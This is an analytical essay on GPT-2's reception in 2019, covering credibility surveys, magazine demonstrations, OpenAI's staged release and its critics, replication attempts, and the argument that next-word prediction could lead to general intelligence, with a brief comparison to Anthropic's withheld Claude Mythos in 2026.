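The significance of passing a skim depends on which kinds of program the reader is trying to tell apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program able to reason would get a page past a skimming reader 95 per cent of the time, a program that had mastered only style 80 per cent of the time, and a typical program of 2018 only 5 per cent. The style-only program is then 16 times as likely to pass as the 2018 program, but the reasoning program is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as the style-only one. On these figures, GPT-2's success was strong evidence of progress since 2018 but almost no evidence of reasoning.

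Reading the samples carefully is a better test of reasoning, and GPT-2 did badly on it. But one contradiction proves little, because the program picks at random among 40 tokens and may pick one to which the model gave a low probability, as might have happened with "four". Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for so many errors, especially in samples that OpenAI chose for their quality.

One of Constantin's readers called GPT-2's mastery of style the big result, since earlier programs could do little more than use vocabulary that suited the context. This reader had never expected GPT-2 to find the deeper structure of a subject, which would require a single consistent model of the world. Constantin claimed only that explicit reasoning was generally beyond the machine learning of the time. She left open whether a larger model could learn it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who compared the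 samples to dreams, was more hopeful that one could.

### How readers rated GPT-2's news stories

Constantin relied on her own reading and a few acquaintances, but Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University ran surveys. In August 2019 OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72 per cent of one group of their respondents had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from a larger number to imitate how a propagandist might work, so the result partly reflects that person's choices.

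*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a later study by Kreps and McCain that did not use this selection. They generated stories from one news prompt with three sizes of GPT-2, and 200 people rated the output of each for credibility on a ten-point scale.

| Model size | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
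| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(The first two are the models that OpenAI's original paper listed as having 345 and 762 million parameters.)

Larger models scored higher, as they had on most of the zero-shot tests, but the second doubling in size added much less than the first and may have added nothing. Assuming individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference between two groups of 200 would have a standard error of 0.2. The first gain, 0.65, would then be too large to put down to chance, while the second, 0.19, could easily be chance. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, from November 2019, called the largest model's score only "marginally greater" than the next one's and gave this as a reason for being more inclined to publish the model.

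The study measured whether people believed a story, not whether they thought a person had written it or whether it made sense. It included no human-written story for comparison, so a score of 6.91 might be close to what real journalism would get or well below it. The earlier survey did include real articles, but it compared them with hand-picked GPT-2 articles. Neither survey shows how an unselected GPT-2 story compared with a real one. The later one also used only a single prompt, so it can't show whether the scores would hold for other subjects.

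*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* also collected studies that asked people whether a machine had written a text. In work by Ippolito, paid online workers did little better than chance. In another experiment, people detected 54 per cent of machine-written texts unaided and 72 per cent with GLTR, a program that highlights each word according to the probability a language model assigns it. Top-k sampling made GPT-2's text smoother for readers but also easier for software to detect, because every word in the output is among the model's 40 most probable at that point, while human writers occasionally use much less probable words.

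OpenAI's report also describes readers explaining errors away. Constantin had noticed the same habit in herself. When she couldn't follow a paragraph, she assumed the fault was hers and the author had a point. She suggested treating such a paragraph as if one had never read it, a policy she called "default to null".

### Demonstrations in the press

The best-known magazine demonstration was John Seabrook's *The Next Word* (2019) in *The New Yorker*. For the article, OpenAI fine-tuned the full GPT-2 on the magazine's non-fiction since 2007 and some older classics, which took less than an hour. At the end of each section of the online version, readers could click a button to see GPT-2's continuation.

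Seabrook also gave GPT-2 the opening of Lillian Ross's 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway, which was not in its training data. GPT-2 continued with a plump dog, "a tiny cow of the same name", and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. Seabrook overlooked the cow and the gravy at first. He had never encountered a machine that wrote so fluently, and he assumed that anyone who could write like this would know about cows. The text became stranger as he kept clicking for more, and after three or four tries it had drifted far from Hemingway.

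Seabrook then made a small test out of a reply from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had called GPT-2's prose "superficially plausible gobbledygook". He had GPT-2 continue Pinker's explanation and asked people to guess where the machine took over. Almost everyone failed, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director. The passage has six sentences, so a random guess among the five breaks between them would be right one time in five. The join was hard to see, but that isn't evidence that GPT-2 had followed the argument, and it hadn't. GPT-2's first sentence is an objection that the view Pinker had just put forward wrongly ties meaning to intent. In the second, the separation of the two is described as an illusion, which would mean that they are tied after all.

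*Danger* (2019), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, used Seabrook's article to warn against judging a system by demonstrations. It quoted the engineer John Pierce, who had written in 1969 of "glamor and (self-) deceit" in speech recognition research. Spectators tend to generalise too far from what they see and to credit machines with human qualities, while people who want to show off a system keep the successes and discard the failures. The post's author suspected that Seabrook had done some of this, and a note at the end of Seabrook's article acknowledges that the magazine generated more than one continuation for each section and selected the one to print.

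A commenter on the post pointed out that Seabrook had also not shown what GPT-2 wrote before the fine-tuning. He credited it with capturing the magazine's cadences, but without that comparison readers couldn't tell how much the magazine's archive had contributed. The same commenter spotted a mistake in the Hemingway passage, where GPT-2 wrote "a plump dog, that had been a common visitor" instead of using "which", as *The New Yorker* would have.

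The Language Log post was less convincing on two other points. It argued that GPT-2 would probably be of little use for deception, since fake articles would keep revealing the program's ignorance of the world. But Constantin's acquaintances and the Cornell respondents had read such text without being put off by its errors. The post also argued that Seabrook need not fear for his job even from a GPT-3 or GPT-4, citing the best systems' poor results on the Winograd schemas. By November, a fine-tuned system had come close to the human score on them.

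*The Economist* also asked GPT-2 questions about the year 2020 and published the exchange as an edited interview. According to Frank Diana's blog post *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict the Future?* (2019), the questions included which technologies were worth watching and whether GPT-2 was worried about the misuse of AI. The interview format encourages readers to take the answers as someone's opinions. People had made this mistake with much simpler programs. Seabrook recalled the example of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that the critic Gary Marcus also compared with GPT-2. Editing adds to the problem because it can remove lapses that would remind readers that a program produced the text.

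At least one commentator took the answers as real forecasts. In April 2020, Brookings' *The world in 2020 as forecast by The Economist* credited GPT-2 with predicting turbulence in the world economy, major changes in China and the defeat of Donald Trump, "without all the prejudices of humans". The commentator thought it had already done better than the magazine's human experts. But OpenAI had warned in November that language models have biases, and had looked for biases of gender, race and religion in GPT-2. Some economic turbulence and some change in China are likely in almost any year. Trump did lose, but GPT-2 had learned from pages linked before the end of 2017, so it had no information about the campaign. It also picked its words at random, so the same question might have produced a Trump victory on the next try. To find out how likely GPT-2 was to give each answer, *The Economist* would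 have had to ask the question many times and count the results.

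## The staged release: judging a model that few could test

OpenAI ran the full GPT-2 for Seabrook's article, but most people who wanted to test it had to wait almost nine months. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest of the four versions, with code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training text and the training code. In May it announced a staged release: it would publish the larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the technology news site Synced (2019) reported that day.

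| Released in 2019 | Parameters in the original paper | Parameters as OpenAI later gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million |
| May | 345 million | 355 million |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion |

The two columns of sizes describe the same four models. OpenAI was using the new counts by August, so later writers often list the smallest GPT-2 at 124 million parameters.

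In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners. For each of the four models, it published about 250,000 samples made with top-k sampling and as many made without it. Nobody could have picked so many by hand, so outsiders could now see what the full model usually wrote, though they still couldn't give it their own prompts.

### OpenAI's reasons

In February OpenAI listed four ways people might misuse such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. It did not claim to know that GPT-2 would cause serious harm. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It hoped AI researchers would begin to agree on when to hold results back, a question that people in biotechnology and computer security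 had debated for years.

OpenAI also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It expected the delay to limit how many groups did so at first and to leave time for discussion. The amount of time depended on how hard GPT-2 was to copy.

A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He started from the first GPT, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and do it for about $20,000. He guessed that a successful copy was at least a couple of months away.

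On these figures, withholding GPT-2 would not stop a government that wanted to run a disinformation campaign, but it would keep the model from small organisations that might build defences. Howard also worried that people without access would find the technology "abstract and mysterious" and be unable to make informed decisions about it, but he did not want AI researchers to release dangerous tools without warning. He ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should publish the model.

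### The headlines and the objections

Before the announcement, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, about half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and the combination helped produce a wave of alarming stories. *Wired*'s headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public".

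OpenAI's announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous". OpenAI later explained that it did not know whether the model was dangerous, and that its concern was with text generators in general. Headlines used the phrase anyway. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one of them "overwrought", and in November The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) repeated the phrase in reporting that the model had been released.

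Howard described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Many thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the supposed danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

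Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, who had trained networks to fake product reviews in 2015, accepted that programs like GPT-2 carried risks. But he considered GPT-2 good, ordinary research that any of dozens of strong laboratories might have produced within a month or two. If so, withholding this one model achieved nothing. He also thought that OpenAI habitually promoted immature work to the press, and that it had mixed publicity with a shallow discussion of the dangers.

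Some critics objected to who had seen the large model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, wrote that journalists had seen it but no researchers he knew of had. OpenAI thanked several outsiders for comments on drafts of its announcement, but reading a draft would not have let them test the model.

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made the fullest case for release in an open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from technologies that deceive, such as Photoshop. Secrecy can help with weapons, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. Deception depends on the victim's ignorance, so Zhang thought the best defence was to make people widely aware of the technology's power. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could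 be altered, whereas people today know about Photoshop and are suspicious of what they see.

Zhang also disputed how much OpenAI had demonstrated. He argued that the unicorn prompt was a flattering choice because a nonsensical sentence may seem to fit in a story about English-speaking unicorns. He added that OpenAI had neither fine-tuned GPT-2 nor compared it with BERT in a way that separated the effects of size and design, so it was not obvious that GPT-2 was better than models anyone could download. Other researchers could have run these comparisons themselves if they had had access to the full model.

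Zhang's letter contains an example of the difficulty he was complaining about, because even a careful critic like him misjudged GPT-2's typical output. He had based his judgment on what he took to be the model's unselected samples, but Alec Radford, one of its developers, then told him that he had linked to the wrong page. Zhang published a correction saying that the real unselected samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

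Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people rely on words for almost everything they tell one another, while pictures mostly support a claim already made in words. He worried especially about astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes a mass of ordinary supporters. Campaigners had given themselves away by posting nearly identical messages, but GPT-2 could make every message different.

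Zelikman also answered the charge that GPT-2 was nothing new. He observed that most language researchers were attributing the improvement to more data and computing power, not denying that the model performed well. He considered this a fair criticism but no reason to ignore the result, since it was useful to learn what a familiar design could do with greater resources, and its performance did not seem to have levelled off. He predicted that someone would publish an equivalent model within a few months whatever OpenAI did.

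OpenAI's staff mostly replied that they wanted this argument to happen. Jack Clark, the policy director, asked on Twitter how anyone should assess the risk of a system whose abilities could be found only by testing, and who should do the testing. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, told Zelikman that he was sad for the "tinkerers" who could have built things with GPT-2, but thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far. Later in February, OpenAI staff debated their critics, including Anandkumar, on TWIML's live panel *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*.

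### Attempts to reproduce GPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the full model. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work, most of it in April and May. Google gave him free time on its specialised processors, where the training took about a week, and he also spent €600 to €800 of his own money on computing. He had never worked with transformers before. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

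His copy was much worse than the original. OpenAI had not published all its training settings, so Leahy had guessed some of them. He had also used a different method for adjusting the parameters because the original one needed too much memory. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* he reported new measurements, made with OpenAI's help. On LAMBADA his model had a perplexity of 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. On Penn Treebank it scored 202.29, compared with 36.51. Even the smallest GPT-2, with less than a tenth of the parameters, had done much better on both tests.

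Leahy's first evaluation missed this because he had let training text mix with the test text and used measures he did not fully understand. He had assumed that equivalent hardware and code that closely followed the paper would produce an equally good model. He decided not to release his version. He doubted it could write better than the smallest GPT-2, but he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and that publishing it would undermine what he was now saying about caution.

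Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models, had more success after OpenAI's August release. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, the same as Howard's basic estimate. Google again supplied the computing. The two students adapted the published code of Grover, a similar system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings, so they had to guess less than Leahy did.

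They also had to rebuild the training text, so they followed OpenAI's description of WebText and published the result as OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that the dataset found a new audience when chatbots became popular. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and their attempts to ask Radford and his co-authors about details of the model failed. Even so, they reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and they released their model. Its writing had familiar faults, as when it was asked to continue a tirade against recycling and ended by inviting the reader to join a recycling network.

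Gokaslan and colleagues gave outsiders the best confirmation of GPT-2's prediction scores before November. They were new to the field and came close to those scores with different text and someone else's code, so the scores did not depend on anything secret. Their post reported no results for translation, summarising or answering questions, so it did not test the larger claim about learning tasks from plain text. Leahy's failure suggests that a model with the right number of parameters could still predict text badly if its training went wrong.

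Others besides the students reproduced GPT-2. By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers of similar systems, including the Grover team, held back their largest versions as OpenAI had done.

### The full release

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code or instructions for doing so. It admitted it could not know every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, which showed that misuse was possible.

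OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered this too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Accuracy must be this high because most text online comes from people. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of text and checks a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2. It catches 9,500 of these but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so people wrote about five of every six posts it flags. With an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, it would flag only 990 posts by people.

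The months of delay produced little evidence for the danger described in the February warning, but the absence of known misuse did not show that the warning was wrong. Until November, only the weaker versions were freely available, apart from copies like the one from Brown, and a successful disinformation campaign goes unnoticed. OpenAI said it also went ahead because it wanted to complete a full staged release as a test case for later developers.

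### How withholding affected the evidence

The staged release's clearest effect was to limit who could test the model. In *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, a newsletter for language researchers, Sebastian Ruder thought a discussion of misuse was useful but wrote that outsiders were "missing crucial information" if they could not evaluate the model. Outsiders who wanted to know whether GPT-2 understood what it wrote could point out errors in the samples OpenAI had published, but they couldn't vary the prompt to find out what caused them.

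Outsiders could still check more of the test scores than the headlines implied. Radford and colleagues had used public datasets, so anyone with the skill could test the smallest model on them in February, the next in May and the third in August. After that, outsiders had to trust OpenAI only for the largest model's scores. On LAMBADA, that model was only about 3 points more accurate than the third. The restriction mattered most in the first three months, when people were forming opinions and could run only the smallest model, which had put the Spanish Empire in the ninth century BC. Anyone who judged GPT-2 by that model would have underrated it.

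The release also directed research towards misuse. In August OpenAI named four partner institutions with access to the full model. Cornell was studying whether people believed its articles, Middlebury how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin how well software could detect its text. None of these projects examined whether GPT-2 could reason, or whether its zero-shot results would hold with other prompts. Press coverage had also focused on the release. The Next Web complained that the story had immediately become about the decision to withhold the model, and that few outlets had simply reported the research.

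It is harder to say whether the secrecy changed anyone's opinion of GPT-2's abilities. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and readers who believed them had a reason to discount the samples too. But the best-documented critics judged the work separately from the way OpenAI released it. Lipton called the research good while condemning the announcement, and Zhang rated GPT-2's writing above that of any other language model he had seen. People who never wrote about GPT-2 may have dismissed it because of the fuss, but nobody seems to have measured this.

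The decision to withhold the model was weak evidence that OpenAI knew it had something remarkable, though other readers may have taken it as a sign of that. A laboratory that feared misuse would withhold its model, but so might one that wanted headlines. Even if OpenAI's fear was sincere, it would show only that the company expected GPT-2's prose to fool people. Spam and fake news need fluent text, which a program can produce without being on the way to general intelligence.

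### The comparison with Claude Mythos

The argument resumed in April 2026, when Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described GPT-2 as the last model that a major developer had judged too dangerous to release. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, were now at Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist Gary Marcus described this as the same trick again: "scare, hype, release". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) still expressed uncertainty about whether OpenAI's caution in 2019 had been marketing, but leaned towards the view that it was genuine.

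The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) drew a sharper distinction, based on the evidence each company offered. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A program's maintainers can confirm such a flaw without using the model that found it. OpenAI had no comparable evidence to show in 2019, since readers could conclude from a printed story only that GPT-2 had written it once.

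Anthropic reported that Mythos produced 181 working attacks in a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, while its previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. A working attack can convince an outsider that the model succeeded in that case, but only someone with access to the model can check how often it succeeds.

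## The case that predicting text leads to general intelligence

Four days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, compared it with a dreaming brain in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). A machine-learning researcher wrote to disagree, and Alexander replied the next day with a second essay, *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*. Radford and colleagues had argued that a program predicting web text would learn to do the tasks that web pages demonstrate. Alexander went further, arguing that GPT-2 did a weaker version of what people do when they think.

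Put in order, the optimistic case runs as follows:

1. To predict text well, a program has to model the world that the text describes.
2. Human thought is itself largely prediction.
3. Prediction keeps improving with more data and computing power.
4. Scaling up text prediction could therefore produce general ability.

Alexander supplied most of the argument about the world and the mind, and OpenAI supplied the evidence about data and computing power.

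### Learning about the world from text

Alexander wrote that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world". His main example was GPT-2's continuation of *The Lord of the Rings*. The prompt mentions only Legolas, Gimli and some orcs, but GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf, Frodo and a ring, and had the heroes win and give speeches about remembering the day. One of Alexander's readers noticed something similar in GPT-2's essay on the American Civil War, which read like homework after a prompt that began "For today's homework assignment".

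A program trained only on words might learn such things because one concept can improve many predictions. Alexander gave the example of a person who hears chirping and learns the concept of a bird. The concept helps the person predict whether the chirping will continue, whether something with wings is nearby, and whether the noise will stop if somebody shoots an arrow at it. Training rewards whatever improves prediction, so it should favour concepts like this over a separate rule for each case.

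The obvious objection in 2019 was that associations between words might be enough to predict text. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a post on LessWrong, points out that when GPT-2 gives a sentence a high probability, it tends to give a version with the opposite meaning about the same probability. A reader who had also seen this called it the "GPT swerve", and gave the example of a writer who favours recycling because it does nothing for the environment, and who is therefore against it. The words suit the topic, but a program that modelled the subject would have to keep track of whether recycling helps.

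Steven Pinker made a more basic objection in his reply to Seabrook. He said that speaking is turning a meaning and an intention into words, and that understanding is the reverse. GPT-2 was trained only on the words. Whether that matters depends on how much of the meaning a model could recover from text alone, given enough of it, which nobody knew in 2019.

The samples support a modest version of Alexander's claim. GPT-2 had learned that Gandalf belongs in the same story as Aragorn but, as Alexander admitted, it was inconsistent about whether there were one or two rings. The case for general intelligence depends on this scattered knowledge becoming consistent as prediction improves.

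### Human thought as prediction

Alexander drew on a theory from neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report next and corrects itself when it is wrong. For example, most people fill in the end of "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to" before they notice there is a question. Alexander thought it was an exaggeration to say the brain only makes predictions, but he called prediction "a pretty general algorithm".

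Alexander used the theory to explain why the samples seemed dreamlike. According to the sleep researchers Hobson, Hong and Friston, the senses correct the brain's predictions while a person is awake but not during a dream. GPT-2 likewise continues from a prompt with nothing outside the text to correct it. Alexander also offered a simpler explanation, that dreams and GPT-2's stories both result from weak prediction. Keeping characters and settings consistent may be the hardest part of predicting a story, and so the first part to fail when a predictor is weak. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that a larger model would write less dreamlike stories.

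The researcher who wrote to Alexander still considered GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet and served it back as slurry. Alexander thought the same was true of people, who all blend their experience but differ from GPT-2 in how finely they do it.

Alexander's example was a series of plagiarists. The laziest copies out "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell". A more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo", and another also rearranges the sentence. The most careful understands the idea well enough to put it in any words he likes, and people no longer call this plagiarism. Alexander treated originality the same way. He called Einstein "just a very good pattern-recognizer", and wrote that minor fantasy writers blend Tolkien into another Tolkien, while Tolkien blended history, literature and human experience into a new genre.

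The plagiarists show that there is no obvious break between copying and understanding, but not that a program can get from one to the other by doing more of the same. The last plagiarist can tell which rewordings keep the sentence true and which make it false. GPT-2 was weak at exactly this if it assigned about the same probability to a sentence and its opposite.

*Against LLM Reductionism*, a later essay that quotes the exchange, complains that people often mean different things by "pattern matcher". If the term is broad enough to cover Einstein, it is neither much of a criticism of GPT-2 nor much of a defence, since two systems can both match patterns and have little else in common.

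Sarah Constantin had drawn a narrower conclusion in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, comparing GPT-2 only to people on autopilot. Later neuroscience has not settled which of them was closer to the truth. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-2 and the human brain*, which reports on research comparing the two, says it is still a core question how the brain uses what it learns from prediction to form and express new thoughts.

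A machine might reach general ability by predicting text even if people reached it in some other way, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping, so the optimistic case does not depend on the comparison with people. Alexander used the comparison mainly to answer readers who thought prediction was too shallow to lead anywhere. He wrote that he was "trying to play down humans", not to play up GPT-2.

### More data and more computing power

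OpenAI's evidence that prediction would keep improving was the trend across its four models. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) summarised this trend by saying that performance improved log-linearly with model size. OpenAI's *Better language models* added that others had published similar hypotheses. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was less cautious when he told Seabrook, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things", and then compared the work to alchemy.

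The comparison was apt, and a sceptic could use it. OpenAI had observed that larger models did better, but no accepted theory explained why, so it could not say where the improvement would stop. Its four models were also little evidence from which to predict the effect of making a model a thousand times larger.

Money was another limit. Seabrook reported that the computing power available for AI was growing about tenfold a year. Howard had estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, so at constant computing prices, five tenfold increases would bring the cost of one training run to $5 billion. Cheaper chips would reduce this, but someone would still have to pay very large sums before knowing whether the result was worth it. OpenAI told Seabrook that it expected to invest billions in the coming years, and in July 2019 Microsoft announced that it was investing the first billion. The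 trend could therefore continue for a while if investors kept believing in it.

### From better prediction to general ability

In the second essay, Alexander wrote that GPT-2 had "faculties". It could count from one to five, match a phrase to its acronym, and write something like poetry. It picked up these skills by learning to predict words, without being taught any of them separately. Alexander regarded reason as another faculty and expected that it could develop the same way.

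Alexander made the point with a thought experiment about P versus NP, a major open problem in mathematics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most mathematicians believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it. Alexander imagined a text predictor with almost unlimited data and computing power that had read a vast number of proofs. He argued that the simplest way for it to predict the next step of any proof would probably be to have a model with the same structure as mathematics. Given the prompt "P != NP", it would continue one step at a time until it had a proof. The program would still be matching patterns, but Alexander concluded that pattern matching at a high enough level is intelligence.

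The argument is weakest when it moves from counting to mathematical proof. People count to five on many web pages, and the next number is always the same. But no web page contains a proof that is new, and a wrong step in one may look just like a right one. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Seabrook that GPT-2 was "a very sophisticated card trick". David Ferrucci, who had led the development of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, did not expect machine understanding from these techniques either. He was betting on hybrids that combined learned patterns with explicitly programmed knowledge. Deep Blue supports some of this caution, because it beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else.

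Predicting text is a less narrow task than playing chess, however, because people write about nearly everything they do. *Implications of GPT-2*, another LessWrong post, shows how far some readers took this idea. It imagined a later version of GPT-2 that could produce one side of a conversation well enough to pass for a person, and suggested that this version could then imitate a large group of AI safety researchers working on how to make advanced AI safe. A sceptical reader replied that he did not see how GPT-2 was a step towards passing the stronger versions of a test of passing for a person.

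### Perfect prediction and attainable prediction

Sutskever made the boldest version of the claim in a lecture at the Computer History Museum in March 2019. He said that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding". Gary Marcus later disputed the claim in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient.

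When Seabrook asked about it that summer, Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally and that nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand. He meant that a system that predicts the next word well enough ought to understand, and that one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. This claim is considerably weaker because it doesn't specify how good the predictions must be.

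Since most sentences could continue in several ways, perfect prediction has to mean giving each possible next word its true probability, like the ideal model in the argument of Radford and colleagues. Write p(w) for the true probability of a word w and q(w) for the probability that the model gives it. The model's average penalty, in bits, is then

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 q(w) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

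H(p) is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q) is the extra penalty for the model's mistakes, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Sutskever's original claim was about a model for which D is zero in every context, but real training can only reduce D, not eliminate it.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. When a chemist's report describes an experiment and then gives the result, the chemist only had to read the result off an instrument, but a program predicting the report has to work it out from the description. A program that made such predictions perfectly would therefore in some respects need more knowledge than the people who wrote the text. But the difficulty of the task does not show how much of it a program will learn.

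Unlimited data would also weaken the link between prediction and understanding. With enough text, a program could store every possible context and count what followed, like the counting models that preceded neural networks, and few people would call such a table understanding. Real programs never have enough text for this, so they must find regularities that carry over to new sentences. Alexander's thought experiment deals with the problem by assuming that the program finds the simplest model that predicts well, and much of the argument depends on that assumption.

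A model can also predict text very well on average and still fail where reasoning matters. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on following an argument, and a model gives the right word a probability of 1 in 100 where a better reasoner would give it 1 in 2. The model's extra penalty on that word is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Averaged over a thousand words, that is less than 0.006 bits per word, enough to raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.08. A sceptic can conclude that a model might score very well without learning to reason. An optimist can answer that once a model has learned everything easier, it can improve further only on words like this. The arithmetic is consistent with both views, and only experiments could show whether training reaches that point.

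Matching human performance at predicting text is not enough to establish general intelligence. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes a later comparison in which models easily beat people who tried the task on a website. People understand a great deal without being good at guessing the next word, so a model can outperform them at guessing and still understand less than they do.

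### GPT-2 plays chess

In December 2019 Alexander asked Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had been using GPT-2 to produce poems and folk songs, whether the model could play chess. Alexander describes what followed in *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020). Millions of chess games have been recorded in a standard notation, in which "e2e4" means moving the pawn on square e2 to e4. A program that learned to predict the next piece of text in a record would in effect be choosing the next move. Branwen passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, who had a version running within a week.

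Presser trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on a database of chess games. Each line gave the result, the players' Elo ratings (the usual measure of chess strength), and then the moves. A text predictor imitates its training text, including the blunders of weak players, so Presser used the labels to get better moves. He started the prompt with high ratings for both sides and a win for Black, and the model continued with moves that strong players might have played.

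Presser reported that after an hour of training the model was "pretty good at opening theory". Longer games tended to break down because it made illegal moves, usually around move 11. Openings recur in thousands of recorded games, so a model can play them largely by repeating familiar sequences, but by the middle of a game the position is often new. The game records do not list where the pieces stand, and Presser used a shorter notation in which "e4" gives only the square a pawn moves to. To continue legally, the model has to work out the position from all the moves so far. Its illegal moves suggest that it did this only in part. Presser and Branwen added a filter that rejected invalid moves, so the finished program did not rely on GPT-2 alone to follow the rules.

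Alexander played chess against GPT-2 as White. He opened poorly, GPT-2 lost its queen for no reason, and a few moves later he lost a rook for no reason. He won, though most of the game was close. He plays only once every couple of years and could barely read the board, which the program drew in typed characters. The result therefore puts GPT-2 below a rusty casual player.

A sceptical critic replied that purpose-built programs do far better for far less effort. If a conventional chess program took minutes to set up and beat GPT-2 in 99 games out of 100, the critic argued, then GPT-2's chess was worthless. The figures were hypothetical. This is a good reason not to use GPT-2 as a chess program, but it is less relevant to whether one method can learn many things, since Deep Blue could only play chess. The critic's better point was that nobody had compared GPT-2 with other general learning methods,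 so the experiment could not show that it was unusually good at generalising. Presser had also trained GPT-2 on chess, so its play was evidence that a network designed for language could learn something quite unlike language, but not that training on web text had taught it to play.

Stronger evidence came in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Users discovered that it could play chess at roughly the level of a skilled human, as the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote that week, though he had not yet measured its strength. He noted that earlier learning programs had to be told about the board, the pieces and the aim of the game, and then had to play against themselves. OpenAI had designed this model to write English. Specialised chess programs were still much stronger.

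### What the optimists said about dates

Alexander gave no date for human-level AI in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, and his argument about pattern matching does not depend on one. *Implications of GPT-2* describes what a future version might do but does not say when. Presser claimed only that his experiment showed that a GPT-2 chess program was possible in principle. Ferrucci, on the sceptical side, bet that hybrid systems would succeed, but he set no deadline.

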